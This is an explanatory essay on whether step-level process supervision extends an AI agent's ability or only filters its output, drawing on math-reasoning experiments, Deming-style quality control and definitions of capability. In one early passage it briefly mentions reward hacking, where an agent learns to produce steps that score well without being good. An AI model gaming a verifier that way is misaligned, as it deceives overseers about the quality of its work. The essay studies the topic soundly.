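# Step-level supervision of AI agents: does it extend what an agent can do or only reduce its variance?

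## Step-level supervision and the question it raises

Step-level supervision, which many researchers call process supervision, means checking an AI agent's work one step at a time instead of judging only the finished result. The method emerged in 2022 and 2023 from experiments on language models that solved mathematics problems, and developers now apply it to agents that search the web, write code and operate other software. It often raises the share of tasks that agents complete correctly. This may be because the checking lets an agent do things it could not do before, or only because it discards the bad attempts and keeps the good ones that the agent was already producing.

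An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task in a sequence of steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the agent repeatedly observes a state and selects an action that leads to a new state. For an agent built on a language model, the state is the interaction history, and each action, or step, is a piece of text such as a reply, a code edit or a tool call. A line of written reasoning also counts as a step, so a model working through an algebra problem is an agent too.

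One such problem comes from the screen on which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected human judgements. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is three times its numerator, minus 7. What is the numerator? Suppose that an agent writes:

1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
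5. So x = 7.

The right answer is 14. Outcome supervision compares 7 with 14 and marks the whole solution wrong. Step-level supervision passes lines 1 to 3 and marks line 4, where the agent forgot to multiply the 7 by 2. (Line 5 follows correctly from line 4, so a supervisor needs some rule for steps that inherit a mistake. Lightman and colleagues simply stopped labelling at the first wrong step.)

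The process verifier is the person, program or other model that judges the lines. A learned model that scores them is called a process reward model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sharply distinguishes programs, which check a step against a stated rule, from learned verifiers, which predict whether the step is good. These predictions can be systematically wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) lists bias, poor calibration and reward hacking, in which an agent learns to produce steps that score well without being good.

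If a mistake in algebra is caught late, the agent can still go back and fix it. An agent with tools may have sent the wrong email or deleted a file by then. For this reason, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, regard accurate checking of single steps as critical for tool use.

### What a supervisor can do with a verdict

Once the verifier has marked line 4 as wrong, a supervisor can do four things, and the term "step-level supervision" covers all of them.

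The supervisor can use best-of-N selection, in which the agent writes many complete solutions and the supervisor submits the one whose steps score best. The faulty solution above then loses to a better one. The supervisor can also step in earlier, delete line 4 and have the agent write a new one that continues from line 3. A common variant, beam search, keeps a few of the best partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps, scores those and repeats.

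Third, the supervisor can return an explanation or a correction, such as "the 2 multiplies the 7 as well". *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) contrasts this with sampling and selecting, since the agent revises the faulty step in its existing solution. Finally, the supervisor can use verdicts as rewards in training, so that the agent makes the mistake less often even when nobody is checking.

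These uses differ a lot in how much the verifier contributes to the work. With selection and redrawing, the agent writes every line of the final solution unaided, and the verifier only decides which lines to keep. An explanation can give the agent a fact it did not have, and training changes the agent itself. We can therefore infer little about one use from evidence about another, and much of the writing on step-level supervision rests on evidence about selection.

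### Correct steps and useful steps

A verdict can also come from either a validity check, which tests whether a step is correct in itself, or a progress check, which assesses whether the work so far can still lead to success or how likely it is to.

Suppose the agent had written line 4 correctly, as 5x = 6x − 14, and then added 3 to both sides to get 5x + 3 = 6x − 11. The new line is correct, so it passes any validity check, but it brings the agent no closer to the answer. An agent could keep adding numbers to both sides forever without making an error. Lightman and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their labellers called a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and "positive" if it also moved towards the solution. In the early phase of the project, when solutions were built one approved step at a time, many got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps.

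Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, turned the idea of progress into a number. Let V(s) be the chance that some chosen solver reaches the right answer from state s, and Q(s, a) the chance once step a has been added. The progress made by the step is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

One can estimate both chances by letting the solver finish the problem many times from each point and counting its successes. If it succeeds nine times in ten from both 5x = 6x − 14 and 5x + 3 = 6x − 11, the extra line made no progress. The difference matters more than the raw chance of success, because a poor step from a promising position can still leave the agent better placed than a good step from a bad one. The choice of solver also matters, because a very strong one succeeds from almost anywhere, so every step seems to make no progress.

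The two checks can also disagree in the other direction. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a solver may recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, so a high chance of success does not make the step correct. They treat this as a defect in verifiers trained on success counts. Setlur and colleagues are less troubled by it, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer, and that a supervisor who wants right answers should reward progress. Which check is better seems to depend on whether the supervisor needs to trust the reasoning or only the result.

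The boundary is harder to draw when agents use tools, because an agent often has to try things to learn how its environment behaves. Fan, Chen and colleagues gave their human annotators three labels: +1 for a correct step that advances the task; 0 for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error; and −1 for a wrong or harmful step. The models they tested had particular trouble telling steps labeled 0 from those labeled −1.

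### The two founding experiments

Ought, a research organisation, argued in 2022 for supervising process over outcomes. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a task in ordinary language, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, they trained it on its own solutions that reached the right final answer.

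They measured two kinds of error on the test problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of *correctly answered* problems where human annotators found at least one mistake in the reasoning. In every case the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training of the model | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
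|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Supervising the process barely changed how often the model was right, but it did change how often a right answer rested on sound reasoning. For example, one model trained on answers alone correctly computed that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace figures are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if both annotators had to report a mistake, and 31.7% if one report were enough.

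Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, made the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and a generator built on GPT-4. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of the generator's solutions, most of which looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and scored each solution by the product of those probabilities. For each of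 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions and the reward model picked one.

The solution picked by the reward model trained on step labels was correct on 78.2% of the problems. In the 2024 version of Lightman and colleagues' paper, a reward model trained on final answers reached 72.4% on the same task, and majority voting reached 69.6%. The comparison was not clean because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, but a smaller experiment that varied only the form of supervision also favoured step labels by a clear margin. Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result to scale. They argue that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that a larger amount performs better.

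None of this made the generator any better at mathematics. Lightman and colleagues kept it fixed and deliberately did not train it with the reward model. All 1,860 solutions to a problem existed before the reward model scored any of them, and where none was right, no ranking could help. This is easy to miss in OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the announcement of the work, where the company wrote that it had trained a model to a new best result by rewarding each correct step. The model that learned from the step labels was the grader. The headline figure is evidence of better selection, and it leaves open whether step-level supervision produces a better solver. (Uesato and colleagues did train solvers on step verdicts as well, with gains close to those from outcome-based training.)

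Process verifiers have since become cheaper to build. Developers now take step labels from human annotators, success counts, stronger models or formal proof tools, and many verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers their use in ranking, search, revision and training. Process verifiers work much better on mathematics than on tool use, and *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) still describes reliable step rewards for long agent runs as an open problem.

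### Filtering noise or adding ability

One view is that step-level supervision only filters noise. A verifier that ranks solutions or rejects steps writes none of the solution itself, so the agent could have produced the same result alone on a lucky run. Fan, Cong and colleagues build this limit into their tests. When a verifier chooses among eight solutions, they set its maximum score at the share of problems for which at least one of the eight is right. Similarly, a factory inspector who sorts good parts from bad does not make the machine more precise, and quality engineers use a separate term, process capability, for what the machine can do before any sorting. Even training fits this view to some extent, since a reward can only reinforce steps that the agent has already taken at least once.

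People who think step-level supervision adds ability can accept nearly all of that and still object to the word "could". In the OpenAI experiment, the generator failed one trigonometry problem 999 times in 1,000, and the reward model still picked out a correct solution. Each further step in a long task is another chance to fail, so a flawless unaided run soon becomes too rare to wait for. A system that finishes such tasks at a reasonable cost has an ability that the unaided agent lacks, in any sense a user would care about.

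Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that replacing an outcome-trained verifier with a process-trained one improved performance on one mathematics benchmark about as much as training the underlying model with eight times the computing power would have. They do not put high confidence in any single estimate of this kind. The most direct evidence that step-level supervision extends what an agent can do comes from its use in training. Setlur and colleagues report that agents rewarded for progress solved hard problems that the original model had failed to solve even after a very large number of attempts.

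When the supervisor is more able than the agent, the dispute is mostly about efficiency, because the supervisor can repair whatever the agent gets wrong. It matters more when the agent is more able. If checking only filters, all the ability comes from the agent, and the supervisor needs only to recognise a bad step. Supervisors might still be able to do that on tasks well beyond what they could do alone. Tests that give the unsupervised agent many attempts would also show roughly the most it can do under supervision. If checking adds ability, those tests understate what the supervised agent can do, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to decide whether the agent is safe to use.

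If the added ability comes from the supervisor's own knowledge, passed on through corrections, it will be limited to roughly what the supervisor knows. Some of it can come from elsewhere, since Setlur and colleagues found that progress measured with a weaker solver can improve a stronger one. But Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, human evaluators may need help from models just to find the errors. Uesato and colleagues give the example of designing a computer chip, where anyone can score the finished layout by its size and power consumption, but judging the separate design decisions takes detailed expertise. A supervisor who rejected every decision they could not follow would make the agent more predictable, but quite possibly less able.

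## Capability, inspection and rework in quality control

The idea that inspection does not make a machine more precise comes from quality control, the branch of engineering that deals with variation in manufactured goods. One lathe is enough to illustrate most of its terms, which are exactly defined. Suppose the lathe turns steel shafts with a target diameter of 20 mm, and a shaft works in the finished product if its diameter is within 10 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) of the target. The specification limits are then 19.990 mm and 20.010 mm. These limits depend on what the product needs, so they would be the same for any other lathe.

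### What a stable process can do

No two shafts are identical. Walter Shewhart, who worked at the telephone manufacturer Western Electric in the 1920s, separated the causes of this variation into two groups, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called common and special causes. Common causes, such as slight vibration or small differences in the steel, affect every shaft. A special cause, such as a chipped tool, acts only some of the time. Once engineers remove the special causes, only random variation around a fixed average remains, and the process is stable, or "in statistical control".

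To find special causes, engineers plot measurements in production order on a control chart, with control limits usually set three standard deviations either side of the average. Baudin (2023), in *Process Capability Indices*, notes that only about 0.3% of points fall outside these limits by chance, so a point outside them is a good reason to look for a cause. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, stressed that control limits are not specification limits. Engineers calculate control limits from the output, so a stable lathe can stay within them and still make bad shafts at a predictable rate.

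Deming's example of a motor freight company shows why common and special causes need different remedies. In one year, 150 drivers made 617 recorded mistakes, such as signing for ten cartons and picking up nine. If the mistakes had fallen on drivers at random, at an average of 4.1 each, almost nobody would have made 12 or more. Seven drivers did, and they turned out to have had difficult routes or high mileage. They accounted for 18% of the total, so even if the company had turned all seven into average drivers, more than four-fifths of the mistakes would have remained. Deming estimated that common causes account for about 85% of trouble, and later raised the figure to 94% in a passage the Deming Institute quotes from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Both figures are impressions from his consulting work.

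The term "process capability" first appeared in Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956). The handbook's chapter *Engineering Applications* defines it as the normal behaviour of a process in a state of statistical control, and distinguishes it from performance, which may include avoidable disturbances. The chapter also tells engineers to measure the product before any screening, unless they want to study the screening itself.

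Two indices now express capability as a number. With USL and LSL as the upper and lower specification limits, μ as the average of the process and σ as its standard deviation, NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines them as:

Cp = (USL − LSL) / 6σ

Cpk = the smaller of (USL − μ) / 3σ and (μ − LSL) / 3σ

Cp compares the width of the specification with the natural spread of the process. It doesn't depend on where the process is centred, so a lathe that makes every shaft far too thick can still have a high Cp. Cpk accounts for centring by using the distance from the average to the nearer limit. In NIST's example, the limits are 8 and 20, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is 2. Cp is 1.0, but Cpk is 0.67 because the average is closer to the upper limit.

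If the output is normally distributed and centred, a Cp of 1.00 means that 0.27% of items are defective. At 1.33 the figure is 64 in a million, and at 2.00 it is 2 in a billion. According to Baudin, large car manufacturers demand a Cpk above 1.33 even for non-critical characteristics.

### Perfect inspection of a poor process

If the lathe is stable and its output is normally distributed around a mean of 20 mm, with a standard deviation of 5 µm, the specification limits are two standard deviations either side of the mean. Cp is 20/30, or 0.67, and about 4.6% of the shafts are defective.

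If the factory adds an inspector who measures every shaft and never makes a mistake, the customer receives no defective shafts. The shipped shafts are also more alike than before, because the inspector has removed both tails of the distribution. Their standard deviation is about 0.88σ, or 4.4 µm instead of 5 µm. The lathe has not changed, and 4.6% of the shafts it makes tomorrow will be defective too, though a customer who saw only the deliveries might think the factory had bought a better lathe.

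The indices also give odd results when they are calculated from the sorted shafts. Cp comes out at 0.76, which for a normal distribution would mean that about 2.3% were defective, although none is. Baudin works out the extreme case, in which the process varies so widely that the sorted output is spread evenly between the limits. Every item is good, but Cp is 0.58, and further sorting to the same limits cannot raise it. To find out what the process can do, an engineer therefore has to measure the shafts before the inspector sorts them, as Western Electric advised.

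So far inspection has discarded fewer than one shaft in twenty. Now suppose somebody sets the lathe wrongly, so that the average diameter is three standard deviations (3σ) above the upper limit. Cp is still 0.67, because the width of the specification and the spread of the process have not changed, but Cpk has fallen to −1. Inspection still ensures that the customer receives only good shafts, but the factory has to turn about 740 shafts to ship one. The shafts that pass are on average only about 0.3σ inside the upper limit, while the target is 2σ inside it.

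The number of shafts needed to get one good one rises very quickly from there. With the average four standard deviations outside the limit, about 1 shaft in 32,000 passes, and at six it is about one in a billion. A real lathe has mechanical limits, so there are diameters it will never produce and no amount of inspection can find. The normal curve leaves out these limits because it never reaches zero, which implies that enough inspection would eventually find a good shaft from any lathe.

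### Why quality cannot be inspected into a product

Harold F. Dodge, one of the inventors of modern sampling inspection, said, "You can not inspect quality into a product." Deming quoted him in *Out of the Crisis*, in a passage that Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, reproduces for the Deming Institute. Deming's own description of the practice, according to Curious Cat's *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, was "you burn the toast, I'll scrape." His argument has roughly these steps:

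1. An item is already good or bad by the time anyone inspects it.
2. Removing the bad items leaves their causes in place, so the process keeps making them at the same rate.
3. Inspectors miss defects.
4. The company pays to make each bad item, then to find it, and then to scrap or repair it.
5. A company that wants better quality should therefore work on the process.

The lathe example fully supports the claim about causes, but it also shows that "quality" can mean two things. Perfect inspection did not improve the shafts the lathe made, but it raised the share of good shafts among those the factory shipped from 95.4% to 100%. Dodge's sentence is therefore true only of the shafts made. Baudin takes the customer's view that if the sorting works, every unit received is within tolerance, so for the customer the process is capable.

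Deming could reply that sorting works less well than that in practice. Lean Blog's *Re-visiting Chapter 2 of Out of the Crisis, Part 1* (2010) recounts his example of a company that proofread its documents eleven times and still received many complaints about errors. Deming blamed boredom, fatigue and divided responsibility, because each checker can rely on the others. This is a serious objection to human inspection, but Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, points out that it applies much less to automatic test equipment, which gives consistent results if properly calibrated.

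Deming accepted that the claim about cost depends on the numbers, and he derived a rule for when to inspect. Let k₁ be the cost of inspecting one item, k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through, and p the share of items that are defective. Inspecting everything costs k₁ per item, and inspecting nothing costs an average of p × k₂ per item. The company should inspect every item if p is greater than k₁/k₂, and none if it is smaller. If inspection costs 10 cents and a missed defect costs $50, full inspection costs less than no inspection once more than 1 item in 500 is defective.

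Papadakis, who supervised work on quality systems and inspection technology, compared this rule with several examples from manufacturing. Where the rule called for full inspection, full inspection had saved money. Deming hoped that companies would then improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In several examples, companies had not achieved this over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

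Deming also allowed for exceptions. Curious Cat mentions cases where safety is at stake. Baudin adds integrated circuits, where nobody knew how to build the quality in, and calculations and other paperwork in a bank, where Deming considered mistakes inevitable but intolerable. The exception for integrated circuits has become very large. Electronic Design's *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?*, a chip maker's irritated answer to Deming, reports that 80% to 93% of the chips on a good wafer pass the first test. The manufacturer discards the rest, packages the good ones, tests them again and loses another 1% to 3%. About 99.9996% of the packages it ships are good. Without the first test, 7% to 20% of the packaged chips would have been faulty.

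These exceptions point to a premise missing from the list, that someone knows how to improve the process at an acceptable cost. When this premise holds, Deming's conclusion is very hard to dispute, and it has become official policy in some places. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes a US military standard that favors process control and calls sampling inspection by itself inefficient. If nobody knows how to improve the process at an acceptable cost, sorting may be the only way to get good products.

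### Rework along a line of stations

The claim that inspection comes too late assumes that the item is finished. Suppose instead that a product passes through 100 stations, that each station works correctly 99% of the time, and that a single fault ruins the product. If faults are independent, the share of items that pass every station correctly at the first attempt is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Engineers call this share the rolled throughput yield, and the standards organisation ASTM describes it as a measure of the quality of a series of process steps.

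The factory can deal with the faults in several ways. The table gives the average number of station operations each one takes to make one good product, assuming that inspectors make no mistakes and that a second attempt at a step succeeds as often as the first.

| Inspection | What happens to a faulty item | Operations per good product |
|---|---|---|
| At the end of the line | The factory scraps it | 273 |
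| After every station | The factory scraps it at once | 173 |
| After every station | The station redoes the faulty step | 101 |

Inspecting after every station saves some work even if the factory scraps every faulty item, because nobody spends time on a product that is already ruined. Rework saves more, because an item that fails at station 90 keeps the work of the first 89 stations. On average, each product needs only about one repair.

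Deming called it costly and unsatisfactory to meet a specification by inspection and rework. On this line the rework is cheap, and most of the expense would come from the 101 inspections. The table also assumes that the factory can undo every fault, which is often untrue. A machinist can cut down a shaft that is too thick but cannot add metal to one that is too thin. Chip factories have the same problem. In *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, Leachman (2014) describes inspections between the steps of wafer fabrication that are meant to catch faults such as a skipped step or a wrong recipe, and he counts the wafers lost to these faults as yield loss.

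Whether rework has improved the process depends on what counts as the process. Each station still succeeds 99% of the time, so no station has become more capable. But Western Electric defined a process as any combination of conditions that work together to produce a result, whether as simple as the motion of a hand or as complex as all the operations in a plant. By that definition, the whole line, including its inspectors and repairs, is also a process. It turns almost every item into a good product, compared with 37% of items for the same stations without inspectors.

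### Selective assembly

Rework at least changes the item. In selective assembly, measurement improves the product although nobody alters a single part.

The shafts that passed inspection are all within ±10 µm of their target. If each has to fit into a hole that another machine drilled to within ±10 µm of its own target, the fit depends on the gap between the two. If workers pair shafts and holes at random, the smallest shaft may go into the largest hole, so the gap can vary by ±20 µm around its intended size.

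Suppose an inspector now sorts the shafts by diameter into four bins, each covering a 5 µm range, and does the same with the holes. Workers then pair the smallest shafts with the smallest holes, and match the other bins in order of size. Within a matched pair of bins, the shaft and the hole can each vary by only 5 µm, so the gap stays within ±5 µm of its intended size. To guarantee that fit with random pairing, both machines would have to hold their parts to ±2.5 µm, a quarter of their present range.

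One can still describe this as choosing among parts that the machines already produced. If the holes vary in the same way as the shafts, about 56% of random pairs would have met the ±5 µm limit. However, the chance that twenty random pairs all meet it is only about 1 in 100,000, and selective assembly achieves this every time without throwing anything away. The improvement comes from the inspector's information about which parts belong together, which isn't available to either machine.

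The method avoids leftover parts only if matching bins contain similar numbers, which they will not if one machine drifts. The parts are also no longer interchangeable, so a customer who breaks a shaft needs a replacement from the right bin.

Manufacturers use a simpler kind of binning to get several products from one process. Baudin's oldest example is lead shot. Workers poured molten lead through a sieve at the top of a tower, and the drops solidified as they fell. Drops that were not round enough did not roll properly down a chute and were melted again. Workers sorted the rest by size. Chip makers test each microprocessor at the highest speed first, then at lower ones, and sell it at the fastest speed it passes. Shot that is too small for one grade is right for another, so whether an item is defective depends partly on what else the factory can do with it.

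### The funnel experiment

Deming used a funnel experiment to show that even accurate inspection can make the output worse if people act on the results in the wrong way. In the cases so far, inspection has cost money but has never had this effect. In the experiment, as the Deming Institute describes it, someone drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it, trying to get them to come to rest as close to the target as possible. Even with the funnel directly above the target, the marbles roll a little way in random directions.

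Reshef's *The Funnel Experiment* lists four rules the person might follow. Under the first, the funnel stays above the target. Under the second, the person moves the funnel after every drop to compensate for the last error, so if the marble stops 3 cm to the right, the funnel moves 3 cm to the left of where it was. A short calculation shows that these adjustments do harm, even though they seem conscientious.

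Consider only the left-right direction, and measure distances from the target. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the random distances that the marbles roll, each with variance σ². If the funnel never moves, the variance of the results is σ². Under the second rule, the funnel always ends up at minus the last random roll. The next marble therefore stops at:

xₜ₊₁ = eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

The two rolls are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the results is 2σ². The person has added the last marble's random error, with its sign reversed, to the next marble's. An operator who adjusted the lathe this way after every shaft would raise the share of defective shafts from 4.6% to about 16%, even with perfect measurements.

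The other two rules are worse because the variance grows with every drop. Under the third, the person measures the correction from the target instead of from the funnel's last position. Under the fourth, the person places the funnel directly above the point where the last marble stopped. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, describes the third as a system that "explodes", with marbles swinging from side to side, and the fourth as one that moves further and further from the target.

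Deming called such adjustments tampering. They treat common causes as if they were special ones. He similarly argued against pointing out each defect to a worker whose work is in statistical control, since the worker can do no better and may do worse by trying. The freight company had been sending drivers the same letter for every mistake, whether it was their only one of the year or their fifteenth.

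Engineers in other industries objected that people concluded too much from the experiment. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepted that active correction sometimes increases variance, but wrote that such situations are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. In a chemical plant, for example, a batch of impure raw material may push the results in the same direction for hours, so the last error helps predict the next one.

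If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, the same calculation gives a variance of 2σ²(1 − ρ) under the second rule. With independent errors this is 2σ², as before. If ρ is 0.5, correcting leaves the variance at σ², the same as not correcting, and if ρ is 0.9, correcting reduces it by four-fifths. Whether to intervene after a bad result therefore depends on whether its cause is likely to persist, which cannot be judged from the size of the error alone.

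### Sorting output and changing the process

In *Probability as a Basis for Action* (1975), Deming distinguished two reasons for studying data. An enumerative study leads to action on items that already exist, such as shipping or scrapping a batch of shafts. An analytic study leads to action on the process, to improve what it makes in future. A factory that measures every shaft in a batch knows exactly which ones to ship, but it still does not know for certain whether a new cutting tool would make better shafts next month.

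Inspection records can be used both to sort output and to improve the process. Deming told of a small shoe manufacturer whose operators lost a lot of time rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but the trouble affected every machine and every operator, which pointed to a shared cause. A few tests traced it to cheap thread, and better thread solved the problem. Discarding bad shoes would never have solved it, though a record of where the trouble occurred led to the cause. Hunter likewise defends inspection as a way to collect data on a process but rejects it as a way to keep bad items from customers. A supervisor of an AI agent can use verdicts to sort output, by choosing among finished solutions, or to change the process, by training the agent.

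A supervisor cannot always follow Deming's advice to improve the process rather than rely on inspection. A company that uses another company's model usually cannot retrain it, so it is in the same position as a chip maker that does not know how to make a perfect wafer.

An agent fits the theory better than a factory does in one respect, which is that its process can be stable from the start. Deming described statistical control as an achievement that a factory reaches by eliminating special causes one by one. A model that is not being trained draws its next step from the same distribution each time it is restarted from the same state with the same settings. One can therefore measure its rate of correct steps from that state as precisely as one likes by sampling more steps.

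Specifications apply less well to agents than to manufactured parts. An inspector can check a shaft against its limits with a micrometer, and a shaft within them will work, but a step in an agent's reasoning has no such limits. To state an agent's process capability, an evaluator first has to decide whether an acceptable step is one that passes a validity check or one that passes a progress check, and the two checks may give different values.

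The analogy is weakest where an agent's steps depend on one another. Shewhart's model, as Baudin explains it, treats each measurement as a fixed target plus an independent random error, and the 37% figure for the line of 100 stations also assumes that faults are independent. But an agent reads its own earlier steps before it writes the next one, so if it misunderstands the task at step 3, it may repeat the mistake at later steps. Its success rate on long tasks could then be higher than the product of its per-step success rates if failures cluster in a few runs, or lower if each mistake makes new ones more likely. Macgregor's engineers successfully correct this kind of persistent error, so the funnel experiment is a weaker argument against intervening in an agent's work than in a lathe operator's.

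Dependence between steps also makes it harder to distinguish sorting output from changing the process. Rejecting a shaft doesn't change how the lathe turns the next one. But when a supervisor deletes a wrong line of algebra and keeps a correct replacement, the agent continues from different text, which changes the distribution of every later line. The model is the same, but it continues from a state it might have reached only rarely on its own.

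## What would count as extending an agent's ability

When a supervisor deletes a wrong line and the agent continues from a correct one, the agent may solve a problem it would almost never have solved alone. Whether this is a new ability depends on what "can solve" means. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that AI research has no widely accepted definition of "capability". *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls for one, and distinguishes claims that a model lacks a capability, has it partly, or has it robustly.

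### What "can do" might mean

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in a single attempt. When people say an agent can do a task, they usually mean that p is high. The average of p over a set of tasks, called pass@1, is the success rate a user gets by asking once and taking the answer.

A more generous meaning is that the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the agent's coverage of the task. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define pass@k as the average of this chance over all T tasks:

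pass@k = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The OpenAI generator nearly always failed one trigonometry problem. If its true success rate on that problem is 0.1%, its coverage is about 10% with 100 attempts and 63% with 1,000, and it needs about 2,300 attempts to reach 90%.

Coverage credits the agent with a task even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. Pass@k is therefore the success rate of a system in which the agent makes k attempts and a perfect checker picks one. Coverage can also reward guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested a model on probability questions that had only 30 different answers between them, and it solved every question when given 8,192 attempts at each. Picking at random from those 30 answers would cover 99.9% of the questions with 200 attempts per question. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) avoids the word "coverage" because it suggests that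 each problem is simply solved or not solved.

An agent's reach is the set of tasks that it solves with at least a stated probability within a stated budget, given whatever help is specified. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, use a similar idea, "accessible support", for the behaviours that a model can practically produce under finite budgets. They stress that accessible support depends on the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the available computing power, as well as on the model. Budgets can also be in money rather than attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), for example, converts pass@k into coverage at a given cost.

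A model's measured reach depends heavily on the minimum probability chosen. Dragoi and colleagues also measured the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of its attempts, which is its reach with a budget of one attempt. Across five kinds of mathematics problem, one model solved 14.9% of the problems at least 20% of the time, but only 1.1% at least 80% of the time. No threshold suits every purpose. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, argue that having an ability generally requires reliable success, but that any success at all may be a concern when the ability is harmful, such as producing hate speech.

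On the strictest view, an ability is new only if the agent previously had no chance whatever of success. This view is nearly useless for language models. A model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each token it computes a score z for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

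A language model computes token probabilities with exponentials, which are never zero, so every token has some chance of coming next. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite text therefore has some probability, although many correct solutions are so unlikely that nobody would ever see them.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of writing any proof or program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Harding and Sharadin conclude that very few claims about UNIFORM's abilities are true. But on the strictest view, even a perfect checker could not give UNIFORM any new ability to write text. Anyone who argues that an agent could have produced the same result alone on a lucky run should therefore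 say how probable such a run is, because the same argument applies to UNIFORM.

A language model resembles the normal curve more closely than a real lathe does, because it gives almost every output some probability. But some outcomes do have zero probability. Some systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, and an agent without an email tool cannot send an email however often it tries.

### Luck within a task and differences between tasks

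The claim that step-level supervision only reduces variance also needs an exact meaning. Suppose that someone picks a task at random, gives it to the agent once, and scores a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The score varies partly because the agent may be lucky or unlucky on that task, and partly because some tasks are harder than others. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(score) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

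Here E means the average over tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts prediction variance and data variance. Their sum is always s(1 − s), where s is the average of p. The success rate on one attempt therefore determines the total but not how much of it comes from each part.

Dragoi and colleagues give an example where the division matters. Agent A has an even chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

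| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on one attempt | 50% | 50% |
| Luck within a task, E[p(1 − p)] | 0.25 | 0 |
| Differences between tasks, Var(p) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Success rate with ten attempts and a perfect checker | 99.9% | 50% |

Agents A and B get the same score on a benchmark that allows one attempt per task. A perfect checker makes Agent A almost flawless but doesn't help Agent B, even with a million attempts, because Agent B never produces a good solution to the tasks it fails. Solving those tasks requires changing the agent or giving it something it lacks.

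The checker filters out bad draws, and calling this "reducing variance" is misleading even for an agent like A. Inspection made the factory's shafts more alike, but when a result is only right or wrong, the variance depends on the success rate. If an agent solves every task 10% of the time, the variance is 0.09. A perfect checker that chooses from seven attempts raises the success rate to 52% and the variance to 0.25. With 50 attempts, the success rate is 99.5% and the variance is only 0.005.

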